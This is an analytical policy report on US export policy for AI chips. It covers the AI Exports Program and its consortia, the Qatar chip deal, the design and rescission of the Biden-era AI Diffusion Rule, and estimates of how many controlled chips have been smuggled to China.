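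Ding uses case studies to distinguish between the two explanations. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the new chemical industry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers in many industries adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts. Japan did not overtake the United States, although it led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s and many people expected it to. Ding points out that American businesses adopted computers more widely. In both cases he gives much of the credit to education and training that produced many ordinary engineers, rather than to a few brilliant inventors.

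If AI follows this pattern, wide use matters more than a monopoly on the most advanced model. That supports Sacks's decision to measure success by adoption. It also weakens one argument for denial, that a lead of a few years will settle the contest, unless AI speeds up research so much that the older technologies are no guide.

But Ding's theory is about adoption at home. If a hospital in Doha runs on American chips, Qatar's economy becomes more productive. The United States gets revenue and perhaps some influence, but neither is the gain Ding describes. His policy conclusions concern training engineers more than winning export orders. His history supports stack export only if one adds the lock-in argument, which he did not set out to test.

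The theory poses a particular problem for the argument for selling chips to China. In a 2023 article, Ding found that China scored much worse at adopting new technologies across its economy than at producing them, and he concluded that other assessments overrated its technological power. If he is right, plentiful, good American chips would help China with adoption, where it is weak.

### Partners only, or China too

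"Exporting the stack" can mean either of two policies. The narrower one is to sell to partners so that they do not buy Chinese technology. Fedasiuk (2026) states this position in the subtitle of *AI Exports and the Dream of a "Tech West"* (American Enterprise Institute): America should export advanced computing power, "just not to China". GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* makes a similar case for promoting American AI abroad while keeping the controls on China, because this helps protect the United States itself.

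This version is compatible with denying compute to China. Its supporters disagree with Sullivan's mainly about how many chips third countries may buy, what conditions those countries must accept, and how much leakage to China is tolerable. *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, describes the two policies as parts of one strategy, a "dual-track approach" that tightens access to advanced chips while spreading American technology and security standards.

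The broader policy is to sell to China too, so that it stays dependent on American technology. Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the United States would not sell China its best chips, or even its second or third best, but would sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to the American technology stack. Sacks argued at about the same time that it made no sense to hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for much of it with a less capable chip. Huang adds that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that wherever they build their software, others will follow. A column in Townhall, a conservative website, repeats the argument about research funding, saying that American firms are losing billions of dollars a year that could pay for research and jobs.

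For this policy to work, the chip has to be good enough for Chinese developers to prefer it to Huawei's, but too weak to give China's military or AI companies the capabilities the controls are meant to deny them. There may be no chip that meets both conditions. Even if there is one now, Huawei's progress raises the minimum performance needed to compete every year, so Washington must either allow sales of a better chip or lose the customers.

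The Chinese government can also influence which chips companies use. A private company stays with Nvidia if switching is too expensive, but a government that expects the supply to be cut off can cover the expense or order the company to switch. American officials said openly that they wanted Chinese developers to become dependent, which gave Beijing a good reason to intervene. The United States has since tried selling to China, and the results are better evidence than the theory.

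Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) describes the Chinese market as "massively lucrative" for Huang and compares it to the ring in Tolkien's novels. Nvidia's interest, like Amodei's on the other side, is a reason to check the argument carefully. Think tanks that want strict controls on China also support the partners-only version, so it does not depend on trusting Nvidia.

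### The export programme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on 23 July 2025, the day the Action Plan came out. It directed the Commerce Department to invite consortia of companies to put together complete AI packages for sale abroad. Each consortium had to name its target countries or regions, say who would build, own and run the data centres, and comply with export controls. The order also directed other agencies to support the packages that Commerce chose. Their tools include loans and loan guarantees, equity investments, insurance against political risk, and feasibility studies, according to the Federal Register notice of October 2025.

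In that notice, the International Trade Administration, the part of Commerce that promotes exports, asked the public 28 questions, including which countries should come first and how it should judge proposals. It received 238 comments. Some companies had expected more direction by then. One industry source called the launch "extremely underwhelming" in Axios' *Trump's AI exports program stumbles out of the gate* (2025), and a lobbyist for technology firms said the administration was leaving too much for industry to work out.

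Commerce announced a call for proposals on 16 March 2026 and accepted applications from 1 April to 30 June. The terms are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team, led by an American company called the "anchor member", that can offer all five layers of the stack to foreign buyers. It does not need a buyer when it applies.

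| Layer | What it includes | Main rule on origin or ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Chips, servers, data-centre storage, cloud services, networking | At least 51 percent American content by value, with exceptions |
| 2. Data | Systems for collecting, preparing and labelling data | No members from, or controlled by, countries of concern |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51 percent American, with exceptions |
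| 4. Security | Protection of models and systems | Same as for data |
| 5. Applications | Products for particular uses, such as health care or finance | Same as for data |

A package whose hardware falls short of the 51 percent requirement for American content can still qualify if Commerce finds that it serves the national interest. Some packages might struggle to reach 51 percent because American content means value from manufacturing in the United States, and most of Nvidia's AI chips are made in Taiwan.

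The model rule also has an exception that lets a consortium use a foreign open-weight model, other than a Chinese one, if an American-owned company deploys, secures and supports it. Chinese companies cannot be members, subcontractors or local partners, but they may supply some of the hardware if the consortium discloses it.

Foreign companies from friendly countries can join. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can be the main supplier of hardware or models, as a "National Champion Enterprise", but only for packages that go to its own country. A French company could supply the main model for the third layer of a package for France, but not one for Morocco. Governments that want a domestic company involved can then buy the rest of the package from American companies.

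By the end of June, consortia had submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026) reports that David Fogel, an assistant secretary of commerce, told Congress this was probably three times what officials had expected.

Only 19 companies lead the 33 consortia that Commerce named on 16 November 2026, because several lead more than one. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) mentions Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake among the lead companies. Others are smaller, such as the San Francisco infrastructure company Armada (2026).

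Salesforce's package is an example of what a consortium can offer. It runs on Salesforce's cloud system, and Salesforce's subsidiary Informatica manages the data. Customers get the AI agents through Agentforce, a Salesforce product, and the agents use models from Salesforce and other companies. Stan reports that Salesforce's technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries.

American commercial diplomats show foreign buyers a "menu" of chosen consortia. Officials may also introduce a consortium to foreign governments and support its bids. BIS prioritises its export licence applications, and other agencies prioritise its requests for finance. None of this guarantees a licence, a loan or a customer, and BIS still decides whether the consortium's chips can be exported.

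A second route opened on 30 November for consortia formed around a particular deal. These "on-demand" consortia need to supply only the layers the buyer wants. This answers a practical objection to the first round, since a government that already has data centres may want only the security software. CNAS (2025) had recommended that the programme take a flexible, modular approach to deciding which firms could take part.

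The American AI Exports Program became the American SI Exports Program after the official switch from "AI" to "SI", and the office that receives the proposals is now the National SI Center.

### Deals so far

Commerce signed an agreement with Qatar a week after it named the 33 consortia. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), the department will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. The agreement sets security requirements, including checks on customers and on remote access, and BIS is to monitor compliance.

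Even if each were only as fast as an H100, the 300,000 chips together could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about four days at peak speed. A country that had no part in building frontier AI will host enough chips for such a run, though they will not all be in one place or under one owner.

The announcement does not mention the export programme. The programme helps companies find buyers, whereas two governments negotiated this deal, which settles how many chips Commerce will license. In November 2025, Commerce similarly approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. The Gulf deals show that governments with money want American chips, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the programme's menu of packages wins orders.

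The administration has also signed "Technology Prosperity Deals" with some partners. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI Exports Program Comments*, these include commitments to promote exports of trusted AI stacks and to work together on industry standards. The deals are statements of intent and do not oblige anyone to buy a particular product. The first project marketed under the export programme itself was a data centre in South Korea, according to Winter-Levy and Tawil's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026).

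### Would the sales happen anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil support the idea of an export programme but think this one may endorse deals that companies would make anyway. They write that the Commerce Department has left the main strategic choices to industry while telling companies little about which markets matter or what foreign governments want. Companies will therefore propose selling familiar products to customers who already want them.

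Other analysts share the worry. consensusdrift's *An AI Exports Program Without a Map* calls the problem "commercial gravity", and adds a "political gravity" that pulls officials towards deals favoured by well-connected people. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) warns that industry could free-ride on the government's efforts, or that the government could claim credit for sales it did nothing to bring about. Salesforce, for example, already has government customers in 30 countries, so a new contract in one of them might or might not owe something to the programme.

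Official support should be judged by how much it changes the likely outcome, not by the value of the signed contract alone. Suppose it raises the chance of a $1 billion sale to a loyal ally from 95 to 97 percent. On average, that adds $20 million of exports. If the same effort raises the chance of a $200 million sale from 20 to 50 percent in a country that is also considering Huawei, it adds $60 million on average and is more likely to keep a rival out, even though the contract is only a fifth as large.

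The government cannot support every export deal, so officials have to choose among them. The Foreign Commercial Service, which runs the programme overseas, has about 200 people and works in roughly a third of American diplomatic posts, although Fogel says those posts cover about 95 percent of the world economy. The Institute for Progress' *America's AI Exports Program* calls the programme's funding "modest" and expresses doubt that the government has the diplomatic or technical capacity to make deals in every market. CNAS recommends reserving public funds for strategically important exports that the market would not deliver, and concentrating on "swing markets" where companies may invest less than the country's importance warrants.

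One of the defenders' answers is that timing matters. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, written before the programme opened, Anton Leicht wants the United States to capture markets while China is still increasing its chip production. On this view, a sale that would have happened anyway is still worth promoting if it happens sooner, because the buyer commits before a good Chinese offer exists. The argument is sound if lock-in is as strong as its supporters think, but it also requires moving quickly, and almost sixteen months passed between the executive order and the first list of consortia.

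Defenders can also point out that a company cannot remove some obstacles itself. A foreign bank may want assurances about regulation that no supplier can give, and a government may want an AI contract to form part of a wider relationship with Washington. Winter-Levy and Tawil accept this, and in such cases would have officials find out what the buyer needs, invite American firms to bid and let the buyer choose. The call for proposals already favours markets where American involvement could "materially influence" a choice between American technology and that of a country of concern. But Commerce can still approve a package for any market, and it set no limit on how many it would approve.

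Fogel's 78 applications are weaker evidence. They show that companies want the government's endorsement and a quicker licence review, but not that the companies had trouble selling without the endorsement. Their interest is unsurprising, since applying takes little more than paperwork.

Winter-Levy and Tawil admit that a better design would not remove the difficulty. The deals that most need government support are also the most likely to become expensive failures, because companies often avoid a project for good commercial reasons. And the countries where China is a serious competitor are also the most eager to keep buying from both China and the United States. They suggest that officials consider whether the customer in each deal is serious, whether the country could choose either supplier, and whether the use would be hard to move to another supplier later. The on-demand route makes those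 questions easier to ask, because each application concerns a particular sale to a known buyer.

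## What the AI Diffusion Rule did and why it was withdrawn

Consortia in the export programme still need BIS's permission to ship controlled chips. The Biden administration had tried to set worldwide terms for that permission with the Diffusion Rule. BIS announced the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office and six months before President Trump ordered the export programme.

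The rule restricted sales to most countries, yet the officials behind it also presented it as a way to spread American AI. In its fact sheet, the White House called it essential that the world's AI run "on American rails" and that the United States not "offshore this critical technology". In BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier AI in the United States and closely allied countries while helping American AI spread globally.

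These aims are compatible if a government can separate using AI from building it, and the rule assumed it could. Most countries could get American chips in large numbers to run models and train ordinary ones, while the largest training runs and the weights of the best closed models would stay with the United States and a short list of allies.

### Who needed a licence

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text of the rule, which requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to any destination but makes exceptions that remove much of this requirement.

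The most generous exception covered 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. A buyer there needed no licence as long as its ultimate parent company also came from one of the 18 or from the United States. These sales were almost unrestricted, though not entirely, as the White House claimed when it said that "no restrictions" applied. The buyer had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to rent the chips to outsiders for training the largest models. If its purchases reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send BIS a copy of the certificate.

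The barred group, at the other end, was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China. BIS kept its presumption of denial for these places and for their companies, wherever those companies operated.

All other countries fell into a middle group, including Poland, Portugal, Israel, Switzerland, India, Singapore, Brazil and the Gulf states. Gulf buyers had needed licences since 2023, but the rule was a new restriction for Portuguese and Brazilian buyers.

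### What the middle group could buy

Any buyer outside the barred group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. BIS applied the limit to the buyer's ultimate parent, so a company could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

A buyer in the middle group needed a licence for larger orders. BIS would presume approval until the licences for that buyer's country reached a total of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, for the whole period from 2025 through 2027. Once a country reached this cap, BIS would refuse further applications. The rule gave no buyer priority, so one early order could use up most of a country's allowance.

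BIS set the cap in TPP rather than chips, so a chip twice as powerful used it up twice as fast. At the rate of improvement that Del Sozzo and colleagues measured, an allowance that covers 50,000 of the best chips at the start of a three-year period covers fewer than 12,000 of the best available at the end. The country still has the same computing power, but by then other countries have much more. In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, BIS defended fixing the numbers three years ahead as giving industry predictability. It left the years after 2027 open.

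A government could raise its country's cap to up to double the original by signing an agreement with the United States that required it to align its policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security with American ones. BIS left a place in the rule to list these countries, but had none to list when it published the rule.

The largest quantities were for companies that BIS had approved in advance as validated end users. There were two kinds:

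- A **national validated end user** could come from any country outside the barred group, and BIS approved it for one country at a time. Its limit in that country started at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) in the first quarter of 2025 and rose each quarter to 5,064 million (about 320,000) in 2027.
- A **universal validated end user** had to have its headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners. With a single approval, it could build data centres almost anywhere. It could put no more than 7 percent of its worldwide AI computing power in any one middle-group country and no more than 25 percent in all of them together. An American company also had to keep at least half in the United States.

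None of these chips counted against the country cap. The cap of 50,000, often cited as the most chips a middle-group country could have had, limited only ordinary licensed sales. A country with one national validated end user at its full allowance could have hosted 370,000 H100s by 2027, plus any chips the large American cloud companies chose to install there.

Approved companies had to accept detailed security conditions. They had to stop depending on advanced chips and certain networking equipment from Chinese suppliers, have no ties to Chinese military and intelligence bodies, vet their staff, and report their chip holdings to BIS twice a year. Server rooms could not have windows. A national applicant also had to show that it could prove its chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals between the chips and secure servers nearby.

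### The control on model weights

The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, which no earlier BIS rule had done. The threshold was initially 10^26 training operations. Above it, a company needed a licence to send the weights to any country, and BIS would presume denial for recipients headquartered outside the United States and the 18 partners. Companies headquartered in the United States or a partner country could still move their own weights to secure data centres elsewhere, except in the barred group. An American developer could therefore keep a model on servers in São Paulo and sell access to a Brazilian bank, but it could not give the bank the weights.

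BIS exempted open-weight models. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open-weight one, even if its training had passed 10^26 operations. This was sensible, since there is little point in guarding weights when an equally good set is free to download. But it meant that anyone, including a Chinese company, could loosen the US control by publishing a better open-weight model.

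A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to models trained abroad on American chips. A Brazilian company that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips in Brazil would have needed an American licence to send the weights to another country, or even to another Brazilian company.

Approved data centres also had to protect these weights against theft over the network. BIS told them to find every interface through which somebody could extract a model's weights in six months or less, and to limit access at each one to a narrow, well-defined channel. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, this covers any connection that can carry more than about 127 kilobytes a second, a rate far below that of an ordinary home internet line.

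### A cloud company that wants 60,000 chips

Suppose a cloud company in a middle-group country wanted 60,000 H100s for a new data centre at home. At 15,824 TPP per chip, the order would total 949.44 million TPP.

The small-order exception does not help the company, because at 1,700 chips a year its order of 60,000 would not be complete until the thirty-sixth year.

An ordinary licence is not enough either, because the country cap is 49,924 H100s. Even if the company applied first and took the whole cap, leaving nothing for the government or any other large buyer, it would be about 10,000 chips short. It could add 1,699 chips under the small-order exception in each of the three years, but the total of about 55,000 would still be too few.

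If the company's government signed an agreement that doubled the cap, the new cap would allow nearly 100,000 H100s, and the company's order would take up about 60 percent of it. The company would need to show BIS a purchase order, and the licence would generally last one year. But it would first have to persuade its government to sign the agreement, and competitors could still use up the larger cap before its order was approved.

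The remaining route is to become a national validated end user. The limit for the second quarter of 2025 was 949.5 million TPP, enough for the order and three more chips. The company would have to remove Chinese equipment that falls under the rule, pass an annual security audit by an accredited assessor, and give BIS a list of its customers. It also could not train a model above the weights threshold without permission, even though its chips would be capable of it. At peak speed, they could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 20 days.

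This route might also have required the cooperation of the company's government. In one passage BIS wrote that it "may" seek assurances from that government before approving a national validated end user, but in another it required an arrangement between the two governments. BIS withdrew the rule before companies learned which reading it would apply.

An American cloud company that wants to put the same 60,000 chips in the same country applies once for universal status, which BIS aimed to decide within 30 days, and gives 180 days' notice before shipping chips to a new location. Under the 7 percent limit, it must own the equivalent of at least 857,000 H100s worldwide. To add another 7,000 in that country, it must own another 100,000 worldwide, at least half of them in the United States. It can reach the full 7 percent in three middle-group countries and still have 4 percent left for the others.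 It must meet the same security standards and the same limit on training, but it does not need the host government to sign anything in advance.

| Route | Most H100s allowed in the country | Does it cover 60,000? |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | About 1,700 per buyer per year | No |
| Ordinary licence | About 50,000 for all buyers, 2025 to 2027 | No |
| Ordinary licence after a government agreement | Up to about 100,000 for all buyers | Yes, if other buyers leave room |
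| National validated end user | About 40,000 in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | Yes, from the second quarter of 2025 |
| American company with universal status | 7 percent of its worldwide computing power | Yes, if it owns at least 857,000 |

A French or Japanese cloud company could have done the same as the American one, without having to keep half its chips in the United States. But the White House expected the 7 percent limit to allow "hundreds of thousands of chips" in other countries, which implies a company with nearly three million in total, and few companies anywhere owned that many.

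The rule combined denial with export by letting large numbers of chips into the middle group most easily when a company from a trusted country owned them. This served Washington's aim of denial because a company such as Amazon or Microsoft would control who used the chips, and its aim of export because local customers would build on American services. For a country that wanted its own cloud industry, this was a much worse offer than buying the chips itself, which many countries in the group could do without a licence before the rule.

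### Objections and replies

On the day the rule came out, Nvidia called it misguided and complained that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The claim about gaming computers was mostly wrong, because BIS kept an existing licence exception for chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. Companies could use that exception for sales anywhere outside the barred group.

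Nvidia's commercial objection was stronger. The White House answered that the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations, fell under the 1,700-chip limit and needed no licence. This exemption would have loosened the rules for buyers in the Gulf, who had needed a licence even for a single server. But Nvidia's revenue depends on how many chips it sells, not how many orders it receives. For example, if 95 customers order 100 chips each and five order 50,000 each, the exempt orders make up 95 percent of all orders but less than 4 percent of the chips.

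Allies outside the list of 18 objected to their place in the middle group. The list included ten members of the European Union and left out the other 17. Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, had the same cap as countries with no American alliance. The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement, saying that the Union was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The division was also awkward for the single market, because a cloud company could serve Polish customers from Germany, but a Polish company could not buy chips on the same terms as a German one.

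The White House described the 18 as places with "robust technology protection regimes" and aligned interests, and BIS could have defended the list by pointing to differences in how well countries enforce export controls. But BIS published no test that excluded countries could pass to join the list. A government agreement could only double their cap.

In April 2025, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Lutnick to withdraw the rule. They made the usual case for stack export, that buyers who could not get enough American chips would turn to China (a loss of sales known as backfill). The new administration thus faced pressure from its own party as well as from industry and allies.

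Others doubted that BIS could enforce such a complicated scheme. It would have had to keep a running total for every country in the middle group, check company-wide percentages, and audit data centres around the world. The small-order exception was a weak point, because 36 seemingly unconnected buyers could have collected 60,000 H100s in a year without a licence. BIS did require advance notice of shipments of 3.2 million TPP (about 200 H100s) or more, and certificates for smaller ones within 30 days of export. It would therefore have had records, but its staff would still have had to notice that the 36 buyers had the same owner. Still, sellers had previously needed no licence to ship any number of chips to many of these countries, so the rule would have given BIS more information than it had before.

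The main argument for the caps was that they would keep frontier training in trusted countries. Cheap electricity and government money could otherwise draw the biggest data centres to places where American officials have less control over the chips and the model weights. This concern is serious, but the caps alone would not have resolved it. At peak speed, the 50,000 H100s allowed under an ordinary cap could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over three weeks, and the 320,000 allowed to a national validated end user could do so in less than four days. Preventing such runs therefore depended mainly on the rule's condition against them, which BIS could enforce only by knowing what companies did with chips they already had. The caps could still stop any middle-group country from matching American computing power as the frontier moved on.

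### The withdrawal of May 2025

BIS had given companies 120 days from publication to prepare, which put the main compliance date at 15 May 2025, with some security requirements following in January 2026. The delay was meant to give companies time to study the rule and comment on it, but it also let the Trump administration decide whether anyone would have to comply.

Commerce announced on 13 May, two days before the deadline, that it would rescind the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department objected that the rule would have "stifled American innovation", burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule* records similar complaints from allies and leaders of the American AI industry. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and said it would publish a formal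 rescission notice and issue a replacement later.

A department cannot repeal a regulation with a press release, so the rule did not end that day, although many accounts say it did. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that Commerce "announced" a rescission on its web page but "initiated" one in the PDF version dated the day before. Commerce later told GAO that it had only begun the process.

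Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents that BIS issued with the announcement. All three concerned China, and they show which parts of the denial policy the new administration wanted to keep.

The first was a policy statement on chips used to train AI models. As the law firm Miller & Chevalier explains, BIS warned that "catch-all" controls might apply to chips sold to a data centre that used them to train models for companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. Catch-all controls require a licence because of what the exporter knows about the end use, even when the item and destination would not otherwise need one.

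The second document advised companies on how to avoid diversion and listed warning signs in buyers. According to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025), BIS recommended asking whether a data centre had the infrastructure to run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips. That is enough to power and cool roughly 7,000 H100s. A buyer that orders thousands of chips without the facilities to run them may be planning to send them elsewhere. A senior BIS official said the bureau would seek larger penalties from exporters that ignored warning signs or made too few checks.

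The third document, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), warned that advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, were "likely" to have been developed or produced in violation of American export controls. General Prohibition 10, which was already part of those controls, forbids people to deal in an item when they know that somebody has broken, or is about to break, the rules in connection with it. Anyone using the chips therefore risked enforcement action. Wiley names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples.

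This warning served both policies. It penalised Huawei for allegedly evading the controls, and it gave data-centre operators in third countries a legal reason to prefer Nvidia. The Diffusion Rule had also tried to discourage the use of Chinese chips, by making approved companies give them up. The new approach dropped the American quota but kept the pressure on buyers to avoid Huawei.

### A rule in force that nobody enforced

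BIS never issued the replacement. In its spring 2025 regulatory agenda, it proposed to rescind parts of the rule and write "a more streamlined framework", and it sent a draft global rule to the White House for review in February 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Meanwhile, the Diffusion Rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations.

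In early 2026 the law still contained a worldwide licence requirement, but BIS was telling exporters they could ignore it. The rule had also rewritten parts of the older controls, so companies that disregarded all of it could not always tell which older duties still applied. This is how the doubts about Chinese subsidiaries abroad arose.

In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO whether the announcement was itself a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect, and Congress can then vote to overturn them. Commerce argued that it had only told its own staff how to use their discretion, which an agency can usually do without writing a rule. For example, an agency can decide to prosecute some kinds of cases before others.

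GAO disagreed in a decision of 12 May 2026. It accepted that the planned rescission was unfinished and not yet open to review. But it found that the order not to enforce the rule was final, applied to everyone and suspended every duty and permission the rule created. GAO also quoted Commerce's claim that its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which was hard to reconcile with the argument that the decision was an internal matter. GAO concluded that Commerce should have sent the announcement to Congress before it could take effect.

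The decision made companies less certain that they could safely rely on a press release, though it did not force Commerce to start enforcing the rule. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against the Diffusion Rule, because the government has five years to bring a case for an export violation. A later administration could in principle have pursued sales that the present one had allowed, but companies that had relied on BIS's public statement would have had a strong defence.

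BIS removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, a little over 18 months after Commerce said it would be withdrawn. BIS made the change in the rule that restricts remote access by Chinese companies, and did not mention the removal in its press release. According to Morrison Foerster, the bureau deleted the control on model weights and several licence exceptions, and went back to requiring licences for particular groups of countries, with five more added.

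Two parts of the rule survived. One is a licence exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which lets companies send chips to private firms abroad for development, production or storage without a licence if the final customers are outside the barred group. Chips often pass through several countries between the factory and the customer, and without the exception each stop could require its own licence. The exception became more useful in November 2026, when BIS extended licence requirements to Malaysia, where many companies package and test chips.

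The other part of the Diffusion Rule still in effect is the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Before January 2025, American law covered a chip made in Taiwan only if it was going to certain countries or companies. The Diffusion Rule extended this to every destination, because a worldwide licence requirement would otherwise have missed most of Nvidia's products. BIS has abandoned the licence requirement but kept the extended reach, which it now relies on to control chips in data centres anywhere that serve Chinese customers. A future administration could also use it to bring back worldwide licensing without extending the law again.

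### What the rule can teach

The Diffusion Rule is poor evidence about whether country caps work, because its main requirements never applied to a sale. No country reached its cap, and BIS last updated its public table of progress towards the caps on 15 January 2025, the day it published the rule. Neither critics who call the rule a failure nor supporters who think it would have stopped diversion can know how many chips smugglers would have collected through small orders, or how many customers Nvidia would have lost to Huawei. The Federal Register (2025) counted 67 public comments by mid-May, but the commenters could only predict the rule's effects.

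The rule is better evidence about politics, because American companies and allied governments objected quickly, before its caps had blocked any sales. Many of the objections arose because the rule ranked friendly countries by name. BIS could have applied the same security checks to every data centre without ranking Poland as less trusted than Spain, and the validated end user programme already did most of this. But BIS would have had to inspect more data centres, and country groups exist partly to save officials that work.

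Timing also weakened the rule, which was meant to get governments to change their policies in exchange for more chips. A government will only make that trade if it expects the restriction to last, and an administration with one week left could not promise that. Foreign governments had good reason to wait for the next administration, and waiting turned out to be the right decision for those that wanted fewer restrictions.

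Parts of the Diffusion Rule's design survived its withdrawal. The Qatar agreement splits its chips between a national company and American-run data centres, much as the rule would have split them between its two kinds of validated end user. But countries now get chips through negotiated deals instead of published rules. A company in Lisbon could have read the Diffusion Rule's limits and conditions and compared them with those for its rivals in Madrid or Warsaw. Negotiation lets Commerce set terms to suit each country and refuse a risky one without insulting a whole group, but a buyer cannot know in advance what it will have to offer, or whether the next administration will honour the deal.

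## Can controlled chips be kept out of reach?

Deals such as the one with Qatar require BIS to find out what happens to hundreds of thousands of chips overseas. Compute denial fails if enough of them end up serving China, and stack export increases the number of places they can leak from. Ansari points out that the export rules rely on someone to check how a buyer uses a chip after the sale, notice when it moves to another country and stop a barred company from renting it, but provide no means of doing so.

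Chinese users can access controlled chips in two ways. One is diversion, the illegal shipment of chips to China. The other is remote use, where a Chinese company uses the chips over a network while they stay in another country, such as Malaysia. Remote use was mostly legal until November 2026.

### How many chips have reached China

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. The most detailed estimate, from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is that chips with the combined computing power of about 660,000 H100s had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of the AI computing power in China and about 3 percent of the world's.

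Epoch AI, a research group, estimated this number in two ways. The first started with the smuggling cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch lowered that total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China, where reselling the chips is legal, by the number of chips each one handles in a year, and gave a median of 700,000.

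The two results are close, which is somewhat reassuring, but both depend on guesses. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling about 200 to 12,000 chips. It guessed, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, that investigators and reporters detect about a quarter of smuggling, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. If 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China, the total smuggled would be about 190,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

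Two cases, involving the server maker Supermicro and the cloud company Megaspeed, also account for nearly 90 percent of the alleged total. Prosecutors had not proved either case in court when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026.

An earlier estimate comes from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) gives a median of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stated stocks implied about 100,000 H100s, although CNAS considers that figure unreliable. The newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI converts all of them to H100-equivalents, with 90 percent ranges in brackets:

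| Period | CNAS for 2024, extended by ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |
| 2025 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Total through 2025 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

These are not independent measurements. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI modelled its estimate of the Chinese market on CNAS's method.

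Customs records are a separate source of evidence on smuggling. A September 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* shows that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. But if the whole gap consisted of smuggled AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, about 180,000 H100-equivalents would have passed through Malaysia.

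Tracing individual shipments reveals far less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade through public records, found 50 diverted shipments worth a total of $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the problem. The shipments it found amount to less than 0.5% of the gap in the Malaysian figures, so an official who relied on such records would miss nearly all of it.

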